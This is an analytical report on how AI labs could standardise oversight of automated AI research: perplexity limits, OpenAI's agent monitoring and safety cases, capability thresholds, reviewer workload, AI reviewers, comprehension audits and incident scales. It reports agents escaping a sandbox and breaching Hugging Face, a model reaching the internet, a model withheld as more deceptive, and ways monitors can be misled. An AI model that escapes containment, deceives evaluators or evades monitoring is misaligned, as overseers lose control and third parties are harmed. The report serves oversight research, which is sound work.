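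That is the first evidence that two labs can use the same measure, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and said labs might have to report bits per byte and use other datasets in future. He also endorsed OpenAI's transparency and promised to keep publishing scores, a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop at a particular score.

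Several independent researchers welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought limiting it would be much better than limiting computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a lab that finds a better training method can build a stronger model with the same chips. A cap on chips would not restrict that improvement, which would show up in the model's perplexity if it came in pretraining.

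Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if outsiders can't yet compare them between companies, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures, though he says he has no inside knowledge. Anthropic may have a legal reason not to publish them. It had just sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz points out that it was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which securities law makes new disclosures risky. He also notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named a specific alternative.

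Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The delay applied to the stage of training that perplexity measures, but it depended on a date rather than a perplexity score. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's second post.

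The Spanish technology site Xataka, in *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos*, also suspects a commercial motive, since the company that supplies the measure gets to lead the industry. The Hindustan Times questions whether Anthropic or the makers of open models would accept a shared cap. These doubts are reasonable. A lab behind OpenAI would be accepting a cap that OpenAI had already approached, and rivals that agreed to one without legal backing would run the antitrust risk of any joint slowdown.

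### What perplexity can add to a standard on RSI

Perplexity measures what a model can do, but not how autonomously a lab does its research. Two labs could each train a model that scores 0.75 while working very differently. At the first, people choose every experiment and check every result. At the second, agents do both and nobody reads their work. The first lab could adopt the second's methods without changing its model's score.

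Pachocki regards this as an advantage. He thinks that counting how many researchers AI has replaced misses the possibility that AI's part in research on better pretraining methods alone could cause a sudden change. The loss would reflect such a change even if every measure of automation stayed flat, but it would not identify the cause, because a larger computer or a clever human researcher can also lower the loss.

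In September OpenAI asked for measures of both "RSI-relevant progress" and the amount of autonomous research inside a company. Perplexity could help measure progress if labs also test finished models, but measuring autonomous research would still require counts of agents' work and records of who checked it. A limit on perplexity might make automated research safer indirectly, by restricting the ability of the models that do it. But research agents depend heavily on reasoning and tools, and perplexity doesn't capture gains from either, so a lab could automate much more of its research without getting closer to the limit.

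How fast the score falls could be more useful than the score itself. Suppose a lab's log-perplexity has been falling by 0.04 a year and then falls by 0.04 in three months. A standard could require the lab to explain the change to reviewers before its next large training run, and to disclose which of the ideas behind it came from agents. This would work even if labs used different datasets, because each lab would be compared with its own past. But the review would come only after the faster progress had begun, so it could not replace a rule that stops a particular automated process so that people can examine it.

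## The developers' rules for when human review begins

Frontier developers already have rules that interrupt automated research for human review. Some stop a single agent mid-task, some pause a training run, and a few could halt a company's whole research programme. These rules are the obvious starting point for the review triggers that OpenAI's September proposal left unspecified, but the broader ones are vaguer. Two companies could argue for months about whether their research as a whole had become too fast, whereas a person can be examining an agent within minutes of it breaking out of its test environment.

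### Stopping a single agent

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a system that monitors its agents as they work. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several layers in this system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

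People become involved when the system raises an alert, which OpenAI wants to happen within 30 minutes of the suspicious activity surfacing. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agent can keep working in the meantime, for up to an hour after the activity surfaces if both targets are met.

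Starting human review within an hour would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face case. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox (their closed working environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied that incident before it finished the system, so the replay was a fairly easy test. Better evidence comes from a September incident in which a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

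The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors. A lab that spends $100 million a year running such agents would spend another $20 million monitoring them. A rival without the rule could spend that money on research, an advantage that a common standard could remove.

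Rules can instead require approval in advance, as permission lists do, so that nothing happens during the review. This is safer than an alert but takes more of people's time, and companies would have to agree on which actions to list.

Neither method does much to keep research from moving too fast. An agent that runs 500 legitimate experiments crosses no boundary and may need no special approval, but thousands of such agents could double the pace of a lab's research.

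### Safety cases for training runs

The next kind of rule applies before the agents start. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It often has tools, so it can do damage long before its release.

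OpenAI wants the documentation to develop into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using them to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

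A safety case links a claim to evidence. For a training run, the claim might be that the model can't reach the internet, and the evidence might be that other strong models spent a week trying to escape from the same sandbox and failed. The developer has to explain why a week was long enough, and why the model in training won't become better at escaping than the models that tested the sandbox. The second point is difficult because training is meant to improve the model, so evidence from the start of a run may be out of date by the end. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

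Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team documents how it will train the model to behave and how it will contain and monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and sets out the results in a dissent report, to which the team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

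Under the same guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This is stricter than the August rule, which relied on people to pause the activity.

OpenAI also suggested tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with a specific threshold for blocking them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This could become a precise trigger for human review if developers agreed on a test and a numerical threshold. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

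According to IT之家, one guideline says labs should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data or grades for other models' work. For example, a model might grade two million answers for three successors before the lab discovers that it was secretly lenient towards cheating. The lab would need to know which answers those were before it could undo the damage. This guideline is the most specific to recursive self-improvement because it deals with faults that pass from one generation of models to the next.

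Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but wanted more people to have a veto, including board members and technical staff, so that power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also doubted that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His first point matters more for a common standard. Three executives with separate vetoes protect well against one executive's bad judgement, but they all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. Giving one veto to an outsider would help offset that shared incentive to keep a run going.

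### The gate before wider internal use

A newly trained model begins to contribute to recursive self-improvement when a lab's staff use it to build the next one. OpenAI introduced a check near that point for Astra, which Lehane called a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". The model had to pass tests of its behaviour before more employees could use it.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a similar rule for frontier models in general. A model moves from sandboxed research to employee use and then to public release, and each move requires a safety review. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

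The gate tests how a model behaves and how well the safeguards around it work, so a well-behaved model could pass even if it would triple the pace of research. Researchers can also use a model in the sandbox before it reaches the gate. A standard for automated research would have to specify whether work on the model's successor may begin in the sandbox.

These reviews can stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. But OpenAI still planned to train the same base model further, so the research continued. The decision was also easier because customers would have disliked those faults. Reviewers would find it harder to block internal use of a model that makes researchers faster.

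### Thresholds for a whole research programme

Three leading developers have thresholds for the point at which AI speeds up or takes over AI research itself.

| Developer | Threshold | What has to happen | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers in 2024 |
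| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | There is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Human scientists |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | The model causes a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
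| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | The human team |

OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities. Meeting either indicator is enough to reach the "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a replacement by December.

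At the High level, OpenAI has to tighten its security controls. At Critical, it has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company that had written that standard in advance might not have to halt, but it would still have to meet it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The framework has no deadline for the decision.

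An OpenAI model has reached the Critical threshold once, for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and 25 days later it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. It had already begun taking precautions by then. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Jobs that already met the rules continued, so the "halt" was partial in practice.

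In February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and clarified the definition in version 3.1. On the three estimates of the link between productivity and progress described earlier, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 14%, 26% or 35%.

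Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, shortly before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The company's tests should raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold, and its internal safety councils then review a response plan.

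### Leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI's Critical threshold has a leading indicator, which should show that a speed-up is coming, and a lagging indicator, which shows that one has already happened, but neither is well timed.

In OpenAI's example of the lagging indicator, a step between generations takes four weeks, so it would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, the company could complete six such steps before the threshold applied, which is more than two years of progress at the 2024 pace. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of May 2026, puts the delay at about three years of progress. At five times the normal speed, that much progress would take roughly seven months.

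The critique contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. A lab that stayed at four times the 2024 pace would make four years of progress every year without ever meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic's lower threshold is safer, but it also takes time to confirm. If "sustained" meant six months, a lab at exactly twice the old pace would have made a year's progress by the time it had to respond.

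The leading indicator could trigger a halt too early. If an agent designed better experiments than any scientist but the lab had only enough chips to run a few of them, research would hardly speed up, and a halt would have large downsides and prevent little. The indicator could also trigger a halt too late. Anthropic's staff say its acceleration came mostly from AI helping people, which requires far less than a superhuman scientist. A lab could therefore see a large speed-up before it reached the indicator meant to predict it.

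One of OpenAI's two answers to the charge that its rules take effect too late is that the High threshold comes before Critical, and that the company should already have made significant progress by then on the safety and security work that Critical requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from 2025, agreed that High was not set too high, because models below it aren't frightening in this respect. High is a sensible place for a warning, but the safeguard it requires for self-improvement is better security, so nobody has to review the research itself.

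The other answer is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever OpenAI cannot rule it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on its legal duties, says the company has done this with its models. It did so with Astra's hacking ability, where testers could give the model a protected system and see whether it got in. No such test exists for a speed-up that must last several months. After one month at five times the old pace, OpenAI would be unable to rule out that the pace would last. Halting then would leave the words "several months" with no effect, but waiting would depart from the cautious approach. OpenAI makes such decisions by "holistic judgment", so it is hard for outsiders to predict what it would do.

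That document has a separate scale for loss of control, which covers self-improvement. Its top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. A superhuman research agent that was easy to monitor would meet the leading indicator for Critical but not the full description of the top tier. The same model could therefore be classified differently under one company's two documents, as it could under documents from different companies.

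### Baselines and who decides

The comparison with 2024 gets harder each year. Many of today's researchers weren't at OpenAI then, and those who were would struggle to say how fast they would work now without agents. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, the company also has not defined a "generational improvement" or given a way to compare releases. The step from o1 to o3 was between two early reasoning models, and nobody knows how many such steps separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

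Instead of referring to 2024, a standard could state that year's progress as an agreed number of points on a particular index. Developers could then keep using that figure after people had forgotten how they worked in 2024. They would have to keep the scale consistent as harder tests replaced the old ones.

They would also have to choose the same baseline period. Suppose AI improved by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, but by 16 points in 2024 alone. A lab whose AI now improves by 24 points a year is moving at 2.4 times the long-run average and 1.5 times the 2024 rate. Under a twofold limit, the lab would have to stop if the standard used the long-run average, but not if it used the 2024 rate.

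Each developer also decides for itself whether its models have reached the threshold. According to the May critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluators when it documented GPT-5.5. The critique proposes a halt once METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. Independence would be a clear improvement, but the two-month limit isn't usable yet. It equals roughly 330 working hours, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is either far below that or fairly close to it, depending on how METR scores cheating.

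The "built-in escape hatch" described in the critique is another problem with self-judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI says it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception may be reasonable for one company acting alone, because holding back a capability that anyone can already buy achieves little. It would be a serious flaw in a shared standard, because one company's breach would excuse all the others.

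The developers partly accept the case for outside judgement. Anthropic let METR assess its acceleration, and OpenAI wants auditors to have enough access to verify its safety cases. Neither step would let an outsider decide whether a company has crossed a threshold.

### A fixed delay

Anthropic can avoid most of the measurement by using a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation and voluntary steps towards them. One step is for Anthropic to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

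The wait begins when a new model arrives and ends after a fixed number of days, so nobody has to estimate a speed-up or recall what research was like in 2024. People and older models can presumably continue the research in the meantime, so the rule slows work only slightly while new models take months to build. It would have a larger effect if labs could build new models very quickly. With a 14-day wait, a lab could hand its research to a new model at most 26 times a year, and with a 90-day wait, at most four times.

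The rule still needs to define a new model, because a lab that improved the same model a little every day could claim it never had a new one. Two weeks is also short for a review, and a delay only helps oversight if people use it to examine the model and can extend it when they find something wrong.

### Stopping at the same point

For two companies to stop at the same point, a standard would have to define the speed-up as one quantity, such as progress on a named set of tests, and measure it against one baseline. It would also need a rule for how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI. Suppose a lab is progressing 2.4 times as fast as before, and extra computing power alone would have made it 1.3 times as fast. Dividing 2.4 by 1.3 attributes a factor of 1.85 to AI, while subtracting the 0.3 gain from computing power gives 2.1. With a limit of two, the lab would have to stop if the standard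 used subtraction, but not if it used division.

The measurement will have a margin of error, and the standard would need a rule for handling it. METR's interval for Anthropic, for example, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Attribution aside, a twofold limit would apply if the standard used the top of that interval but not the bottom. A cautious standard could use the top of the interval to start a review and require more certainty for a halt. Both companies would need the same outside evaluator, or evaluators who used the same method, with access to unreleased models on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, a lab measured every three months could stop well before an identical lab measured once a year.

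"Stop" also needs a definition. One company might stop training new models while its agents continued designing the next one, and another might take its agents off research entirely. A halt would have to cover experiments with older models, since researchers can shift their work to other models, as they seem to have done when OpenAI restricted Astra. Every company would also have to meet the same condition before restarting, because one that could restart after writing a plan would resume much sooner than one that had to show that its safeguards worked.

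Even with all of this settled, the companies would probably not reach the limit at the same time. The leader would have to wait there, possibly for months, while its rival caught up, and an agreement without government backing would be most likely to break during that time.

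## Whether human reviewers can understand and keep up with the work

A review trigger sends an agent's work to a person, which does little good if that person has fifty other alerts waiting or can't follow what the agent did. The labs have published little about how their reviewers cope, but there is detailed evidence from an ordinary software company whose programmers handed much of their work to AI.

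### Review at a software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

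The company reached its target in ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase, because He et al. estimated a gain of about 1.5 times when they compared developers with coworkers in the same month.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

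People did more substantive reviewing even though the percentage of pull requests they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later, and the number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65. The number they didn't comment on quadrupled, from 61 to 245.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests reviewers spent the extra time understanding the code. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds.

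Thinner review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature. These results are only mildly reassuring, because a high merge rate means little once reviewers approve more without comment, and staff may have used AI for safer changes. None of these measures would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain.

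The company chose part of this shift, since it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. But it measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which captured the extra output and not the loss of human review. The study can't show how much review AI labs have lost, because it covers one company with generous AI budgets and measures software changes, not research. Its finding on reverts is especially hard to apply to AI labs. People tend to complain about a broken product feature, but a badly analysed experiment may produce only a plausible number that the lab uses to train its next model.

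Data from open-source projects suggest that thin review is common elsewhere. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI, which is closer to the labs' work. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The paper also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

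### How many people a trigger needs

A lab can't have people read everything its agents do, so it has to choose what they see, and this can still leave a lot of work. Suppose a lab's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 need human review. A monitor catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,990. Reviewers then get about 1,009 flags a day, of which nine are correct. At 15 minutes each, the flags take about 252 hours to review, which requires 42 people if each can do six hours of careful reading a day.

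The lab could adjust the monitor to raise fewer flags, but the monitor would then miss more of the real cases. The rates in the table are also invented.

| Trigger | Real cases caught | Harmless runs flagged | Flags a day | Real cases missed a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 99% | 5% | 5,009 | 0.1 | 1,252 |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 1 | 252 |
| Tighter | 70% | 0.1% | 107 | 3 | 27 |
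| Tightest | 50% | 0.01% | 15 | 5 | 4 |

Replacing the original trigger with the tighter one saves 225 hours a day but misses about 730 more real cases a year. The change is worthwhile if a missed case wastes an afternoon, but it is a terrible choice if a missed case lets an agent sabotage a training run.

Another problem with the original trigger is that only one flag in 112 is real. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real case too. If reviewers recognise 80% of the real cases they see, the lab stops about seven of the 10 cases a day instead of nine. The lab would also need 10 or 11 people reviewing at all times to meet a deadline like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm.

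OpenAI's experience suggests that a false-alarm rate of 1% is pessimistic for some monitors. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, or less than two hours of daily review at 15 minutes each. But a low number of alerts doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, though employees could report only what they had noticed. It was designed to detect misbehaviour, so it would not necessarily flag an unintentional mistake in an experiment.

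### AI-assisted review

A lab can also have another AI system examine the flags and pass only the doubtful ones to people. OpenAI uses such a system when its coding agents ask to do something outside their sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked a person. Without the reviewer, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

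People who are asked to approve an AI's requests might not read them carefully. OpenAI found that frequent interruptions led some users to switch off the restrictions or to approve in advance every command that began with "python". An AI reviewer that examines every request could well be safer than a human reviewer whom users bypass.

In the invented example, suppose an AI reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real cases. People then get about 18 flags a day, which take four and a half hours to review instead of 252. But the lab misses 1.9 real cases a day instead of one, and no person reads the 991 flags that the AI reviewer dismissed. The assumed 90% is close to the 90.3% of overeager actions that OpenAI's reviewer refused in a synthetic test.

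The lab therefore has to trust the AI reviewer, but testers at OpenAI misled the company's reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI also warns that the system doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

The reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the agent it checks. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code-review tool that is separate from the code-writing agent but uses the same underlying model. The tool found a smaller share of known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. OpenAI saw no sign that the writing agent had learned to evade the reviewer, but had no direct way to measure this.

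OpenAI deliberately let this tool miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy tool. It wanted the tool to report a possible bug only when the expected benefit exceeded the expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a bug report from an automated review tool takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm causes another 10 minutes of disruption. If a report has a 30% chance of being right about a bug that would waste an hour, sending it loses an average of 4 minutes (18 − 15 − 7), so the tool should not send it. If the bug would waste 100 hours of a training run, sending a report with only a 1% chance of being right saves an average of about 35 minutes. A tool tuned for everyday programming could therefore suppress warnings that an AI lab ought to see.

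AI reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on code changes that had introduced bugs people later confirmed. On open-source code, the best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project to find. A lab's training code is probably more like the private code.

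If this progress continues, AI reviewers may soon find more bugs than people do, and the case for human review will depend less on accuracy. But a lab would still need evidence that its AI reviewer was not overlooking a whole class of faults. Reading a random sample of the flags it dismissed is a slow way to get that evidence. In the invented example, people would have to read about 1,100 dismissed flags, which would take 275 hours, to find one real case. Planting known faults takes much less work, and using a reviewer from another developer would make shared weaknesses less likely. Both methods still need people who understand the research well enough to invent realistic faults and judge the results.

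### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose testing whether people still understand the research. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, would question research teams about their own work, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the lab trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study the records and then question the people who directed the work and accepted its results. These people get short notice so that they can't learn the material just for the audit. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but they must answer the questions themselves.

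The team needs to deeply understand the design, the software's behavior and the reasons for its own main decisions, and to know the findings and their analysis well. Members can divide this knowledge among themselves, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does internally, since no one in the industry can do that reliably.

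Auditors give the team a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and one critical gap is enough to fail. After a fail, the team must pause development of the contribution, and the lab must pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated fails, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't attend the meeting in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until it does attend.

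In a fictional example, a team has built a system that ranks experimental models and automatically promotes the best one. The team explains the design well. When asked how the system handles runs that stop early, the team leader says it excludes them, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. Nobody knows whether the system has ever promoted a model from one of these runs, so the team fails the assessment. Colleagues had reviewed every pull request, and the usual measures showed no problems.

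Bodkin and colleagues prefer an examination to a metric because the published metrics have no obvious point at which a lab should act. OpenAI and Anthropic report how often people intervene in agents' work, but a researcher may intervene because they understood the code or just because the output was wrong. Neither company has said what level would lead to limits. A failed audit is a definite event, so a rule can specify what happens next. However, auditors still have to judge what counts as adequate understanding, and each lab's safety framework would set out how the penalties escalate.

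Random audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a rare failure. If a fraction *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. At 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance, but at 1% the same number gives about 20%. Auditors would therefore also choose some contributions that show warning signs, such as a sharp fall in review comments.

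No lab has tried these audits yet. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, excluding setup. Its results would not be binding. If it found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to detect that they didn't, and the pilot could not show which. Bodkin and colleagues also admit that their grading criteria are immature, that few independent organisations have the necessary expertise, and that those organisations depend on the labs for access.

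Passing an audit doesn't mean the research is right, either. In a second fictional case, an engineer discards an odd test result without good reason but still passes because he understands what he did and can discuss its flaws. Letting him pass is sensible in a test of understanding, since it makes people less likely to hide mistakes, but a lab would need other checks on the science.

Some researchers want to automate AI research without human inspection. If AI review became reliable enough, human understanding might add little safety for the time it takes. The 150 hours are a small part of that time. Staff would spend most of it learning what their agents had done, which could slow research considerably. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until a developer had a strong safety case for doing without it. That is a reasonable default while AI reviewers can still be misled.

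### What a review standard would have to specify

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on requirements for human oversight in their *AI trustworthiness framework*. The document is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that sell AI systems or put them into service. A standard for automated research would need more specific rules about the reviewers.

To check reviewers' competence, the standard should require them to explain, without help from AI, the work they approve. Labs should also test them with planted faults of the kind they are supposed to catch, because someone who is good at finding bugs in code may not notice a misleading experiment.

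The standard should limit how many flags a reviewer handles in a day and specify what happens when the queue exceeds that limit. The software company in He and colleagues' study let more work through with less review. Slowing the agents would be safer. In the invented example, a lab with 20 reviewers could handle 480 flags a day, so it would have to cut its agents to about 47,600 runs, hire more people or improve its monitor. Labs should also report how many reviews produced a written comment, since a count of approvals doesn't show whether anyone read the work.

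A reviewer should have the authority to stop the work without asking the researcher who launched it, and the work should stay stopped until someone outside that researcher's team clears it. Labs shouldn't penalize reviewers for false alarms, because reviewers would then learn to let doubtful cases through. Labs could report how often reviewers stopped work and how often managers overruled them, which would help outsiders judge whether reviewers have this authority in practice.

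## Existing scales and reporting rules for incident severity

After reviewers stop an agent, the lab has to decide how serious the incident was and whom to tell. In its September proposal, OpenAI asks for common severity levels but doesn't define any. Nuclear regulators and software security teams have graded incidents and flaws for decades, and both have learned that people using the same scale can still assign different grades.

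### The nuclear scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) divides its seven levels into incidents and accidents. The incident levels are anomaly (Level 1), incident (Level 2) and serious incident (Level 3). The accident levels are accident with local consequences (Level 4), accident with wider consequences (Level 5), serious accident (Level 6) and major accident (Level 7). Events without safety significance are rated Level 0. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is rated Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 and Chernobyl is rated Level 7.

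A rater scores an event on its effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant, and "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that should prevent an accident. The highest of the three scores becomes the rating. A reactor core that melts inside an intact containment building can therefore get a high rating even if nobody outside receives a significant dose of radiation.

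The third criterion covers near misses. At many facilities, raters work out the worst accident that could have followed if every safeguard had failed, then count the independent safeguards that were still working. They can add one level if the event had a cause that could disable several safeguards at once, or if it exposed bad procedures or a poor safety culture. But an event with no actual consequences can't be rated above Level 3.

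For Levels 4 to 7, the criterion for people and the environment uses the amount of radioactive material released rather than the doses people received. A quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident, so a rating based on doses would make the accident look minor. The same problem arises with AI agents. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and a technician disconnects it within a minute, the small damage reflects the technician's speed more than the seriousness of the lab's failure.

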